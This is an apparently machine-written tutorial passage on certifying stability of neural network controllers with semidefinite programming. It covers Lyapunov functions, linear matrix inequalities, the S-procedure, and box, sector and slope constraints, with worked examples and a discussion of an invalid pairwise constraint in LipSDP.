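# Verifying the stability of neural network controllers with semidefinite programming: constraints, cost and the polynomial alternative

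## What a stability certificate for a neural network controller is

A neural network controller is a neural network that takes in a physical system's state (angles, speeds, positions) at each time step and computes a command for the motors. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning or to imitate another controller, and neither method guarantees that the system will settle where it should. A stability certificate is a proof that every trajectory from a stated set of starting states ends at the intended resting point. It consists of an energy-like function of the state and a list of numerical weights, which anyone can use to check the proof. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation in which the unknowns can be matrices, is one way to find certificates by computer.

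### The closed loop

Engineers call the system under control the plant. The simplest useful model of a plant is linear and moves in discrete time steps:

$$x^+ = Ax + Bu$$

Here $x$ is the current state vector, $x^+$ is the state one step later, $u$ is the command, and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. The controller sets $u = \pi(x)$, where $\pi$ is a feedforward network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies a fixed scalar activation function to each entry of the result. Common activations are tanh and ReLU, which is $\max(0, v)$. Connecting the controller to the plant gives the closed loop, $x^+ = Ax + B\pi(x)$.

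For example, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, used reinforcement learning to train a network to balance an inverted pendulum. The pendulum is a 0.15 kg mass on a rod half a metre long, with a motor that delivers at most 0.7 Nm of torque. Its state consists of the angle from upright and the angular velocity. The network has two layers of 32 tanh neurons and sets a new torque every 0.02 seconds. The plant is slightly nonlinear because the effect of gravity depends on the sine of the angle. Yin and colleagues keep a linear model and treat the difference, $\theta - \sin\theta$, as one more nonlinearity to bound, much as they treat the activations.

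An equilibrium is a state $x_*$ where the loop stays once it gets there, so $x_* = Ax_* + B\pi(x_*)$. For the pendulum, it is the upright position at rest. Yin and colleagues held the network's biases at zero during training, which makes its output exactly zero in that position.

*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2022) uses a two-part definition of asymptotic stability. Trajectories must converge to the equilibrium, and those that start close enough to it must also stay close. The second part excludes a closed loop whose trajectories always converge but first move far from the equilibrium, even when they start near it. If convergence holds from every starting state, the stability is global.

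Physical systems seldom have global stability. Gravity's torque on this pendulum peaks at about 0.74 Nm when the rod is horizontal, slightly more than the motor can supply, so a pendulum released at rest 80 degrees from upright begins to fall whatever the network commands. The useful question is then how large the region of attraction is, the set of all starting states from which the loop returns to the equilibrium. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) points out that this local question is the practical one when states and commands are limited, because a real system may neither have nor need a controller that stabilises it globally.

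### Why simulation is not enough

Simulating the loop from many starting states helps explore the region of attraction, but it cannot prove stability. Each run covers one starting state for a finite time, and infinitely many untested states lie between any two tested ones. Simulation is still worth doing because a single trajectory that settles in the wrong place is enough to refute a claim of stability.

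*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, includes a one-dimensional system that shows how abrupt the boundary between convergence and divergence can be. The system is $\dot{x} = -x + x^3$, where the dot marks the rate of change in continuous time. The state converges to zero from $x = 0.99$ but grows without limit from $x = 1.01$. A thousand simulations started between $-0.9$ and $0.9$ would all converge, so they would not show where convergence fails.

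A dense grid can help if we also make an assumption about how smooth the system is between grid points, but the grid quickly becomes too large to test as the number of state variables grows. With a hundred values per coordinate, the pendulum requires 10,000 starting states, and a system with 50 state variables, the largest that Korda reports on, requires $10^{100}$.

### Lyapunov's argument

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way around this in about 1890. The motion of a hanging pendulum with friction has no simple formula, but its total energy $E$ obeys $\dot{E} = -b\dot\theta^2$, where $b > 0$ is the friction coefficient and $\dot\theta$ the angular velocity. The energy never rises, and it falls whenever the pendulum moves. With a short extra argument about the instants when the pendulum is momentarily still, this shows for all trajectories at once that the pendulum comes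 to rest.

Lyapunov replaced the energy with any function $V$ that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. In continuous time, for a system $\dot{x} = f(x)$, the decrease condition is

$$\dot{V}(x) = \nabla V(x)^\top f(x) < 0 \quad \text{for } x \neq x_*$$

and in discrete time it is $V(x^+) - V(x) < 0$. Both are statements about single states, with no trajectory in them.

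In discrete time the step from single states to whole trajectories takes a few lines. Put the equilibrium at the origin and suppose that $V(x^+) - V(x) \le -\varepsilon\|x\|^2$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$. Add up this inequality along a trajectory $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N$. The left side telescopes, and because $V$ is never negative,

$$\varepsilon\sum_{k=0}^{N}\|x_k\|^2 \;\le\; V(x_0) - V(x_{N+1}) \;\le\; V(x_0).$$

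The bound on the right does not grow with $N$. A sum of infinitely many squares can stay below a fixed number only if the squares tend to zero, so $x_k \to 0$.

The usual choice is a quadratic function, $V(x) = x^\top P x$ with $P$ a symmetric matrix, or $(x - x_*)^\top P (x - x_*)$ if the equilibrium $x_*$ is not at the origin. Finding $V$ then means finding the entries of $P$, which are three numbers for the pendulum. The sets $\{x : V(x) \le c\}$, called level sets here, are ellipsoids.

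A local result requires checking the decrease condition only on some region around the equilibrium. That region is not necessarily part of the region of attraction, because a step can lower $V$ and still leave the region. Suppose the tested region is the square $|x_1| \le 1$, $|x_2| \le 1$ and $V = x_1^2 + 100x_2^2$. A step from $(1, 1)$ to $(5, 0.5)$ lowers $V$ from 101 to 50 but takes the state outside the square, to a point where the decrease condition has not been checked.

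A level set that lies entirely inside the tested region is safe. $V$ decreases from any state in the set, so the next state is also in the set, and the same argument applies at every later step. In the cubic example above, $V = \tfrac12 x^2$ gives $\dot{V} = -x^2 + x^4$, which is negative for $0 < |x| < 1$. The level sets of $V$ are intervals, so all of $(-1, 1)$ qualifies, and in this case the estimate is exact. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* gives an example in which a solution of the local decrease condition is not yet a stability certificate, and notes that existing implementations of its method run a second optimisation to complete the proof.

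### Linear matrix inequalities, and the easy case

A symmetric matrix $P$ is positive definite, written $P \succ 0$, if $z^\top P z > 0$ for every nonzero vector $z$. This is exactly what makes $V = x^\top P x$ positive away from the origin. For a 2-by-2 matrix the test is short:

$$\begin{bmatrix} a & b \\ b & c \end{bmatrix} \succ 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad a > 0 \ \text{ and } \ ac - b^2 > 0.$$

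A matrix is negative definite if its negative is positive definite. A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a matrix to be positive or negative definite, where each entry is a linear function of unknown numbers plus a constant. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, write it as $F_0 + y_1F_1 + \dots + y_mF_m \succ 0$, with given symmetric matrices $F_i$ and unknowns $y_i$. The solutions of an LMI form a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. Convexity lets a solver find the global optimum, up to numerical tolerance, without getting stuck in a local one.

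Suppose now that the controller is linear, $u = Kx$ with a fixed matrix $K$. The closed loop is $x^+ = Mx$ with $M = A + BK$, and

$$V(x^+) - V(x) = x^\top\left(M^\top P M - P\right)x.$$

A linear loop is therefore asymptotically stable if and only if some matrix $P$ satisfies the two LMIs $P \succ 0$ and $M^\top P M - P \prec 0$, which one can combine into a single LMI.

A small invented plant shows the mechanics:

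$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad u = -0.5\,x_2, \quad\text{so}\quad M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The squared distance from the origin does not work as a Lyapunov function, since the state $(0, 1)$ moves to $(1, 0.5)$ and its squared length goes up from 1 to 1.25. Give $x_2$ more weight and try $V = x_1^2 + p\,x_2^2$ with $p$ unknown. The decrease condition becomes

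$$P - M^\top P M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.75 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -1 \end{bmatrix} + p\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.75 \end{bmatrix} \succ 0,$$

an LMI in one unknown. By the 2-by-2 test it holds exactly when $0.75\,(0.75p - 1) > 0.25$, that is, when $p > 16/9$. Minimising $p$ under this constraint is an SDP with the optimal value $16/9$ (a limit, since the inequality is strict). Any larger value, $p = 4$ for instance, proves that the linear loop is stable from every starting state.

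### What breaks when the controller is a network

A network with a single neuron, $u = -\tanh(0.5\,x_2)$, can replace the linear rule. It behaves like that rule near the origin but saturates at $\pm 1$ further out, so there is no longer a fixed $K$ to substitute.

This example is small enough to finish the proof by hand. For any $x_2 \neq 0$, the network acts like a linear controller with gain $\tanh(0.5\,x_2)/x_2$, which falls from 0.5 near the origin to about 0.197 at $|x_2| = 5$. With $V = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$, the decrease condition holds for every gain in that range, so the tested region is the strip $|x_2| \le 5$. The largest level set inside the strip is the ellipse $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 \le 100$, which is therefore proven to be part of the region of attraction.

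The closed loop converges from every state, but the proof shows convergence only inside the ellipse. Outside it, this $V$ can increase. A step from $(6, 10)$, for example, takes it from 436 to about 493. A different quadratic function, $V = (x_1 - 2x_2)^2 + 4x_2^2$, decreases at every state other than the origin and proves global stability. Conservatism is the gap between what is true of a closed loop and what a method can prove. Here a better $P$ eliminates that gap, which is a good reason to let a solver search for $P$.

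For a general network the hand calculation is hopeless, and it helps to see exactly where the LMI fails. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, write the decrease condition as a quadratic form in the state and the network's output together. With the equilibrium at the origin, and without the convergence rate that they include, the form is

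$$V(x^+) - V(x) = \begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} A^\top P A - P & A^\top P B \\ B^\top P A & B^\top P B \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix}, \qquad u = \pi(x).$$

No $P$ can make the matrix negative definite, even though the matrix is linear in $P$ and a solver could handle the requirement. When $x = 0$ and the command $u$ moves the plant, the expression reduces to $(Bu)^\top P (Bu)$, which is positive. The inequality fails on pairs of state and command that the network never produces, such as a full push on a pendulum already at rest upright. The problem given to the solver must therefore specify which pairs can occur. The equation $u = \pi(x)$ specifies them, but it is not linear, quadratic or in any other form that an LMI can express directly.

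Korda proved that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU networks, so no algorithm can answer correctly for every such loop. The proof builds a saturation function out of two ReLU neurons and then uses an earlier undecidability result for linear systems with saturation. Methods based on SDPs therefore give only a sufficient condition for stability. The loop is stable if the program has a solution, but may be stable or unstable if it has none.

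### Separating the activations from the linear part

All the methods based on quadratic constraints begin by rewriting the network so that everything linear in it sits in one place. Yin and colleagues do this by giving names to the input and the output of every activation. For layer $i$, let $v^i$ be the vector that enters the activations and $w^i$ the vector that leaves them. A network with two hidden layers is then

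$$v^1 = W^1x + b^1, \quad w^1 = \varphi(v^1), \quad v^2 = W^2w^1 + b^2, \quad w^2 = \varphi(v^2), \quad u = W^3w^2 + b^3,$$

where $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately. Three of these five equations are linear. Collect them in one matrix and stack the other two:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u \\ v^1 \\ v^2 \end{bmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & W^3 & b^3 \\ W^1 & 0 & 0 & b^1 \\ 0 & W^2 & 0 & b^2 \end{bmatrix}}_{N} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ w^1 \\ w^2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad w = \varphi(v),$$

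with $v = (v^1, v^2)$ and $w = (w^1, w^2)$. Nothing here is an approximation. Training has already fixed every entry of $N$, and a deeper network only adds more rows and columns in the same staircase pattern. For the pendulum controller $N$ has 65 rows and 67 columns, and all the nonlinearity of the network sits in 64 separate scalar equations of the form $w_j = \tanh(v_j)$. A function of two variables with no usable structure has become 64 copies of a curve that anyone can draw.

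Measuring every quantity from its equilibrium value removes the column of biases. If $v_*$ and $w_*$ are the activation inputs and outputs at $x_*$, and $u_*$ is the command there, then $u - u_*$ and $v - v_*$ depend linearly on $x - x_*$ and $w - w_*$, with no constant term. Substituting for $u - u_*$ turns the change in $V$ into a quadratic form in $x - x_*$ and $w - w_*$, which together have 66 entries for the pendulum. The matrix of this form is still linear in $P$. As before, it cannot be negative definite on its own, because nothing yet relates $w$ to $v$. The remedy is to replace each equation $w_j = \varphi(v_j)$ with quadratic inequalities that the true activation satisfies, such as a sector constraint, which keeps its graph between two lines. The S-procedure adds these inequalities to the stability condition with weights that the solver chooses.

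Control theorists studied linear dynamics in feedback with a bounded nonlinearity long before neural networks. In the 1940s, Lur'e, Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union studied a control system with one nonlinear element in its actuator, now known as the Lur'e problem. According to Boyd and colleagues, these researchers checked the resulting inequalities by hand for systems of second or third order. The graphical tests of the 1960s handled larger systems but did not extend usefully beyond one nonlinearity. A neural network has many nonlinearities, and the convex optimisation methods of the 1980s made it practical to treat many at once.

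## Choosing box, sector and slope constraints for the activations

The change in $V$ over one step is a quadratic form in the state $x$ and the activation outputs $w$. It only has to be negative for the pairs $(x, w)$ that the network can produce. Box, sector and slope constraints describe those pairs approximately, in a form suitable for a semidefinite program.

### The S-procedure

Let $z$ be the stacked vector $(x, w)$, measured from the equilibrium, and write $\Delta V(z)$ for the change in $V$. Suppose we know quadratic functions $q_1, \dots, q_m$ that are never negative on the pairs the true network produces. Each inequality $q_i(z) \ge 0$ is a quadratic constraint. The S-procedure looks for weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, the multipliers, such that

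$$\Delta V(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, q_i(z) < 0 \quad \text{for all } z \neq 0.$$

If such multipliers exist, $\Delta V$ is negative on every pair the network produces, because the added terms are non-negative on those pairs and their sum with $\Delta V$ is negative.

Since every term is quadratic, the left side equals $z^\top M z$ for a symmetric matrix $M$, and the condition becomes $M \prec 0$. The entries of $M$ are linear in $P$ and in the multipliers, because each $q_i$ has fixed coefficients. The condition is therefore an LMI, and finding $P$ and the multipliers together is an SDP.

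The one-neuron loop from the previous section shows this in numbers. Its equations are $x_1^+ = 0.5x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2^+ = x_2 - w$, with $w = \tanh(v)$ and $v = 0.5x_2$. For $V = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$,

$$\Delta V = -0.75x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2 - 8x_2w + 4w^2.$$

In the strip $|x_2| \le 5$ the neuron's input stays within $\pm 2.5$, and its output lies between $0.39v$ and $v$. Hence $q = (w - 0.39v)(v - w) \ge 0$ in the strip. Substituting $v = 0.5x_2$ and adding $20q$ gives

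$$\Delta V + 20q = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ w \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} -0.75 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & -0.95 & 2.95 \\ 0 & 2.95 & -16 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ w \end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix is negative definite because the leading principal minors of its negative are 0.75, 0.4625 and about 0.87, all positive. The single number $\lambda = 20$ replaces the hand proof's check of every gain in a range.

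With a single constraint $q \ge 0$, where $q$ is positive somewhere, a suitable multiplier exists whenever $\Delta V$ is negative at every nonzero $z$ satisfying the constraint. This is not guaranteed with several constraints, so the S-procedure can add conservatism beyond what results from the constraints describing the activations only approximately.

### Why the constraints are quadratic

The most faithful constraint would be the activation itself, $w - \tanh(v) = 0$, with a multiplier $\mu$ of either sign. At any fixed $z$, the sum $\Delta V + \mu(w - \tanh v)$ is still linear in $P$ and $\mu$, but we can't establish its sign for all $z$ by checking whether a matrix is definite. We would have to impose a scalar inequality at each of infinitely many values of $z$. Sampling finitely many would leave the values between them unchecked, as a grid of simulations does.

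A polynomial bound of higher degree fails differently. The cubic $v - v^3/3$ lies below $\tanh(v)$ for positive $v$ and above it for negative $v$, so multiplying the difference by $v$ gives an inequality that holds everywhere:

$$vw - v^2 + \tfrac13 v^4 \ge 0.$$

If we add this to $\Delta V$ with a multiplier $\lambda > 0$ and scale $z$ by a factor $t$, the quadratic terms grow like $t^2$ and the last term like $t^4$, so the sum becomes positive for large $t$ whatever $P$ is. Therefore $\lambda$ must be 0, so the cubic contributes nothing. It becomes useful if $V$ and the multipliers can be polynomials of higher degree, as in the sum-of-squares approach. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) uses that approach, and explains that box, slope and sector constraints are the common choices elsewhere because semidefinite programming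 can express them.

With constant multipliers, a constraint can help prove stability only if it is quadratic and holds with equality at the equilibrium. At that point $\Delta V$ is zero and every valid $q_i$ is at least zero, but the whole sum must not be positive. Any constraint with $q_i > 0$ there must therefore have a multiplier of zero.

The rule does not apply to the problem for which researchers first assembled these constraints. In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) studied whether the outputs of a network on its own stay in a safe set for all inputs in a given set. They took quadratic constraints from robust control, where engineers had used them to describe uncertain or nonlinear components, and appended a constant 1 to the vector $z$ so that the constraints could include linear and constant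 terms. The same argument works for closed loops. The analysis replaces the activations with inequalities that they satisfy, so whatever holds for every system that obeys those inequalities also holds for the real one.

### Box constraints and interval bound propagation

A box constraint is a lower and an upper bound on a neuron's input or output, such as $\underline{v} \le v \le \bar{v}$. Interval bound propagation computes these bounds layer by layer. Describe each incoming interval by its centre $c_j$ and radius $r_j$. If a neuron has weights $y_j$ and bias $b$, its input lies in the interval with

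$$\text{centre } \sum_j y_j c_j + b, \qquad \text{radius } \sum_j |y_j|\, r_j.$$

The radius of the input interval is the sum of the worst-case contributions from each incoming value, taken separately. Since tanh and ReLU never decrease, applying them to the ends of this interval gives the output interval, which is then used to calculate the intervals for the next layer.

Take an invented tanh network with two neurons in each of its two layers, for states with $|x_1| \le 1$ and $|x_2| \le 1$:

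$$\begin{aligned} v^1_1 &= 0.6x_1 - 0.2x_2, & v^1_2 &= 0.3x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.2, \\ v^2_1 &= w^1_1 - w^1_2, & v^2_2 &= 0.5w^1_1 + w^1_2 - 0.1. \end{aligned}$$

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v^1_1$ | 0 | 0.8 | $[-0.8,\ 0.8]$ |
| $v^1_2$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | $[-0.6,\ 1.0]$ |
| $w^1_1 = \tanh(v^1_1)$ | 0 | 0.664 | $[-0.664,\ 0.664]$ |
| $w^1_2 = \tanh(v^1_2)$ | 0.112 | 0.649 | $[-0.537,\ 0.762]$ |
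| $v^2_1$ | $-0.112$ | 1.313 | $[-1.426,\ 1.201]$ |
| $v^2_2$ | 0.012 | 0.981 | $[-0.969,\ 0.994]$ |

The bounds are correct but loose from the second layer on. The upper bound 1.201 on $v^2_1$ combines the largest $w^1_1$, which requires $x_1 = 1$, with the smallest $w^1_2$, which requires $x_1 = -1$, so no state produces both. The true range of $v^2_1$ is about $[-1.04,\ 0.66]$, roughly two thirds as wide as the computed one. This error can build up with depth, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

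Yin and colleagues start by choosing a box on the first-layer inputs instead of on the state. For the pendulum, they assume that each of the 32 first-layer inputs stays within $\pm 0.1$ and propagate these bounds from there. The certificate must then guarantee that the state stays in the region where this assumption holds.

Multiplying the two linear bounds turns a box into a quadratic constraint:

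$$(v - \underline{v})(\bar{v} - v) \ge 0.$$

The product is non-negative if both factors are, and the factors cannot both be negative, since $v$ would have to lie below the lower bound and above the upper one. The quadratic inequality therefore describes exactly the same interval. For $v^1_2$ in the example it is

$$(v + 0.6)(1 - v) = -v^2 + 0.4v + 0.6 \ge 0.$$

Suppose that the output bias makes the origin an equilibrium. At the origin, $v^1_2 = 0.2$ and the expression equals 0.64, which is positive, so its multiplier in a stability proof must be zero. The same is true for any equilibrium strictly inside a box. In the stability theorem of Yin and colleagues, the bounds therefore have no multipliers of their own, but they determine how narrow the sectors can be. Newton and Papachristodoulou can include box constraints directly because their multipliers are polynomials, which can be zero at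 the equilibrium and positive elsewhere.

### Sector constraints

A sector constraint keeps the activation's graph between two lines through one point. If that point is the origin and the lines have slopes $\alpha \le \beta$, the constraint is

$$(w - \alpha v)(\beta v - w) \ge 0.$$

Both factors are zero at $v = w = 0$, so the constraint is tight at an equilibrium there and its multiplier can be positive. The sector $[0, 1]$ is global for both tanh and ReLU, meaning it holds for every input, because the output always lies between 0 and $v$. ReLU's graph runs along the edges of this sector. The equation for those edges, together with two linear inequalities, describes ReLU exactly, and the polynomial methods use this description.

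The global sector is easy to write down but often too wide. It includes the line $w = 0$, so a proof that uses it alone must also cover a neuron whose output is always zero. In the one-neuron loop, $w = 0$ means that the controller is off and $x_2$ stays constant. No choice of $P$ and multiplier can then satisfy the strict LMI, although the actual loop is stable from every starting state.

Bounds on the input make the sector narrower. For tanh on $[-\bar{v}, \bar{v}]$, the ratio $\tanh(v)/v$ is smallest at the ends, so the local sector is

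$$\alpha = \frac{\tanh(\bar{v})}{\bar{v}}, \qquad \beta = 1.$$

With $\bar{v} = 2.5$ this gives $\alpha \approx 0.395$, which we rounded down to 0.39 in the one-neuron proof. With the pendulum's $\bar{v} = 0.1$ it gives $\alpha \approx 0.997$, so the first layer is almost linear over the range considered. A smaller box makes the proof easier but limits it to a smaller region of states. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of box sizes and keeping the one that gives the largest certified region.

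For a ReLU whose equilibrium input is zero, the sector remains $[0, 1]$ however small the box is, because the ratio $w/v$ is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. But if interval bounds show that a ReLU's input never changes sign, the two lines bounding the sector coincide. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas use the sector $[1, 1]$ for a neuron that is always active and $[0, 0]$ for one that is always inactive, and both are exact.

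Biases usually move the equilibrium input $v_*$ of a neuron away from zero. A sector through the origin then has $q > 0$ at the equilibrium of a tanh neuron and becomes useless. Yin and colleagues therefore centre the sector on the point $(v_*, w_*)$, with $w_* = \varphi(v_*)$:

$$\big((w - w_*) - \alpha(v - v_*)\big)\big(\beta(v - v_*) - (w - w_*)\big) \ge 0.$$

For tanh on $[\underline{v}, \bar{v}]$ one can take $\beta = 1$ and let $\alpha$ be the smaller of the slopes of the two chords from $(v_*, w_*)$ to the ends of the graph:

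$$\alpha = \min\left(\frac{\tanh(\bar{v}) - \tanh(v_*)}{\bar{v} - v_*},\ \frac{\tanh(v_*) - \tanh(\underline{v})}{v_* - \underline{v}}\right).$$

In the two-layer example, $v^2_1$ has the equilibrium value $-\tanh(0.2) \approx -0.197$. The bounds $[-1.426,\ 1.201]$ give chord slopes of 0.567 and 0.736, so the sector is $[0.567, 1]$. The true range would give $[0.69, 1]$, so the stability proof uses a wider sector than necessary because interval bound propagation gives loose bounds.

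A ReLU's sector is also narrower when the equilibrium is away from zero. If $v_* = 0.5$ and the input lies in $[-0.5, 1.5]$, the chord from the equilibrium to the right end has slope 1 and the chord to the left end has slope 0.5, so the sector shrinks from $[0, 1]$ to $[0.5, 1]$.

A user can also enclose the graph in two or more overlapping sectors. On $[-3, 3]$ the local sector of tanh at the origin is about $[0.33, 1]$, which allows any output from 0.66 to 2 at $v = 2$, although tanh never exceeds 1. A second sector, whose lines meet at the right end of the graph, $(3, 0.995)$, lowers the upper limit at $v = 2$ to just under 0.99. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas illustrate this with three sectors around tanh, and Newton and Papachristodoulou say that two sectors can give better constraints than one when the interval bounds are wide.

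However, the extra sector has no effect in a stability proof with constant multipliers, because its constraint expression is strictly positive at the origin (about 0.31) and its multiplier must therefore be zero. Overlapping sectors that meet away from the equilibrium are worth using when we verify a network on its own or when the multipliers are polynomials.

### Slope constraints between neurons

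A sector constraint relates each point on the graph to one fixed point, so it allows the output to jump between neighbouring inputs. If two neurons receive the inputs 1.0 and 1.1, the sector $[0, 1]$ allows the outputs 1.0 and 0, since each lies between zero and its input. Two tanh neurons cannot produce these outputs, because a larger input to tanh always gives a larger output.

A slope constraint applies the sector formula to differences between two neurons $i$ and $j$ with the same activation:

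$$\big((w_i - w_j) - \alpha(v_i - v_j)\big)\big(\beta(v_i - v_j) - (w_i - w_j)\big) \ge 0.$$

The slope constraint holds when every chord of the activation's graph has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For tanh and ReLU, the global range is again $[0, 1]$. In the example, the second neuron's input is 0.1 higher than the first's and its output is 1 lower, so the left side is $(-1)(0.1 + 1) = -1.1$. Because this is negative, the constraint excludes the pair. The true tanh outputs, 0.762 and 0.800, give about $+0.002$.

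For the range $[0, 1]$, the sector and slope constraints of a whole network combine into one expression,

$$w^\top T (v - w) \ge 0,$$

where the matrix $T$ contains the multipliers. For two neurons with sector multipliers $\lambda_1, \lambda_2$ and a slope multiplier $\lambda_{12}$,

$$T = \begin{bmatrix} \lambda_1 + \lambda_{12} & -\lambda_{12} \\ -\lambda_{12} & \lambda_2 + \lambda_{12} \end{bmatrix}.$$

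A diagonal $T$ uses only the sector constraints. The off-diagonal entries encode the fact that the neurons share one activation function. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas found that this can reduce conservatism considerably, especially in deep networks, because it links neurons in different layers. The pendulum's 64 neurons form 2,016 pairs, which affects how much computation the program needs.

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses pairwise constraints to compute a set that must contain the state of a closed loop with a ReLU network after a given number of steps. Each constraint pairs two neurons in the same evaluation of the network. It is valid because it compares the actual inputs and outputs of a function that both neurons share.

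Local bounds also narrow the slope range, but less than they narrow the sector. Yin and colleagues take the smallest derivative of tanh on the interval as the lower slope bound. On an interval $[-\bar{v}, \bar{v}]$, the slope and the sector both have an upper bound of 1, and their lower bounds compare as follows.

| $\bar{v}$ | Sector: $\tanh(\bar{v})/\bar{v}$ | Slope: derivative at $\bar{v}$ |
|---|---|---|
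| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.786 |
| 1.0 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 2.5 | 0.395 | 0.027 |

The same difference appears in the pendulum's gravity term $\theta - \sin\theta$, which has sector $[0, 0.087]$ and slope range $[0, 0.2548]$ for angles up to 0.73 radians. A slope constraint therefore supplements the local sector constraint rather than replacing it.

### An error with pairwise multipliers

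Pairwise constraints are invalid if they compare changes in the neurons' values rather than the values themselves. An early paper on Lipschitz constants contains this mistake, which is easy to repeat in a stability analysis.

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest $L$ for which $\|\pi(x) - \pi(y)\| \le L\|x - y\|$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$. It limits how strongly a controller can react to a change in the state. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, compute upper bounds on it with an SDP called LipSDP. Their setting is incremental, which means that they evaluate the same network at two inputs and study the differences. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in neuron $i$'s input between the two evaluations and $\eta_i$ the change in its output. For a single neuron with slopes in $[0, 1]$,

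$$\eta_i(\delta_i - \eta_i) \ge 0$$

is a correct slope constraint between two points on one graph. A lemma in the paper also asserts, for every pair of neurons, that

$$(\eta_i - \eta_j)\big((\delta_i - \delta_j) - (\eta_i - \eta_j)\big) \ge 0.$$

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved this with two ReLU neurons. The input of one rises from $-1.5$ to 0 and its output remains zero. The input of the other rises from 0 to 1 and so does its output. Then $\delta_1 - \delta_2 = 0.5$ and $\eta_1 - \eta_2 = -1$, and the left side equals $(-1)(0.5 + 1) = -1.5$. (The matrix form in the paper is twice this expression and should therefore equal $-3$. The printed value is $-2$, but the sign is correct and the disproof stands.)

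The neuron with the larger change in input has the smaller change in output because the two neurons are on different parts of the activation function's graph. The faulty proof shifts each activation to pass through the origin, replacing $\varphi$ with $\varphi(y_i + \delta) - \varphi(y_i)$, where $y_i$ is the neuron's input in one of the evaluations. It then applies a result that requires all neurons to have the same function, which is no longer true because the shift depends on $y_i$.

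The consequences can be extreme. Pauli and colleagues also give a tanh network with two neurons whose output is

$$\pi(x) = \tanh(x + 1) - \tanh(x - 1) - 0.5.$$

The two-neuron network approximates the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Both neurons receive $x$ with the same weight, so their inputs always change equally and $\delta_1 - \delta_2 = 0$. The false constraint then reduces to $-(\eta_1 - \eta_2)^2 \ge 0$, which forces the neurons' output changes to be equal too. Those changes would cancel in the network's output, so the SDP is feasible for an arbitrarily small Lipschitz bound, even though the network's steepest slope is about 0.93.

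Restricting $T$ to diagonal matrices fixes the method. The error affects only LipSDP-Network, the variant that couples pairs of neurons. The variants with one multiplier per neuron or per layer remain sound. Fazlyab and colleagues had described the coupled variant as the most accurate and reported that its results almost matched a simple lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. That closeness is not evidence of accuracy, because an invalid constraint can push the result below the true value.

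Later work mostly avoids the problem. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states LipSDP with a separate multiplier matrix for each layer and no terms that couple layers. In *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025), Shah and Cortés use the incremental slope constraint in a control problem, with a diagonal $T$ whose diagonal entries are all equal. A July 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still cites the original lemma for the set of multipliers, so anyone who implements LipSDP from that lemma needs the correction.

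The mistake matters for stability because measuring every signal from its equilibrium value is also an incremental comparison, with the equilibrium as one of the two evaluations. If two tanh neurons have equilibrium inputs 0 and 2, and both inputs rise by 0.5, the outputs rise by 0.462 and 0.023. The pairwise constraint on the changes therefore fails, as it did for the ReLU pair. The constraint on the actual values holds, but it is strictly positive at the equilibrium, so its multiplier must be zero.

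With constant multipliers, pairwise slope constraints on tanh neurons can contribute to a stability proof only if the two neurons have the same equilibrium input. The pendulum controller meets this condition because its biases are zero, which makes every neuron's equilibrium input zero, but a typical network with trained biases does not.

### Slope constraints across time steps

Comparing a neuron with itself at another time step avoids the difficulty. Its equilibrium input doesn't change between the two times, so both points are shifted by the same amount and lie on the same graph.

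Let $v_k$ and $w_k$ now be the input and output of a single tanh neuron at time $k$, measured from an equilibrium at zero, and let $p_k = v_k - w_k$. The off-by-one constraint, with the slope range $[0, 1]$, is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} w_k\,(p_k - p_{k-1}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } N \ge 0, \qquad p_{-1} = 0.$$

Only the sum of the terms is guaranteed to be non-negative. For example, if $v$ starts at 2 and falls to 1, the terms are about $0.999$ and $-0.607$.

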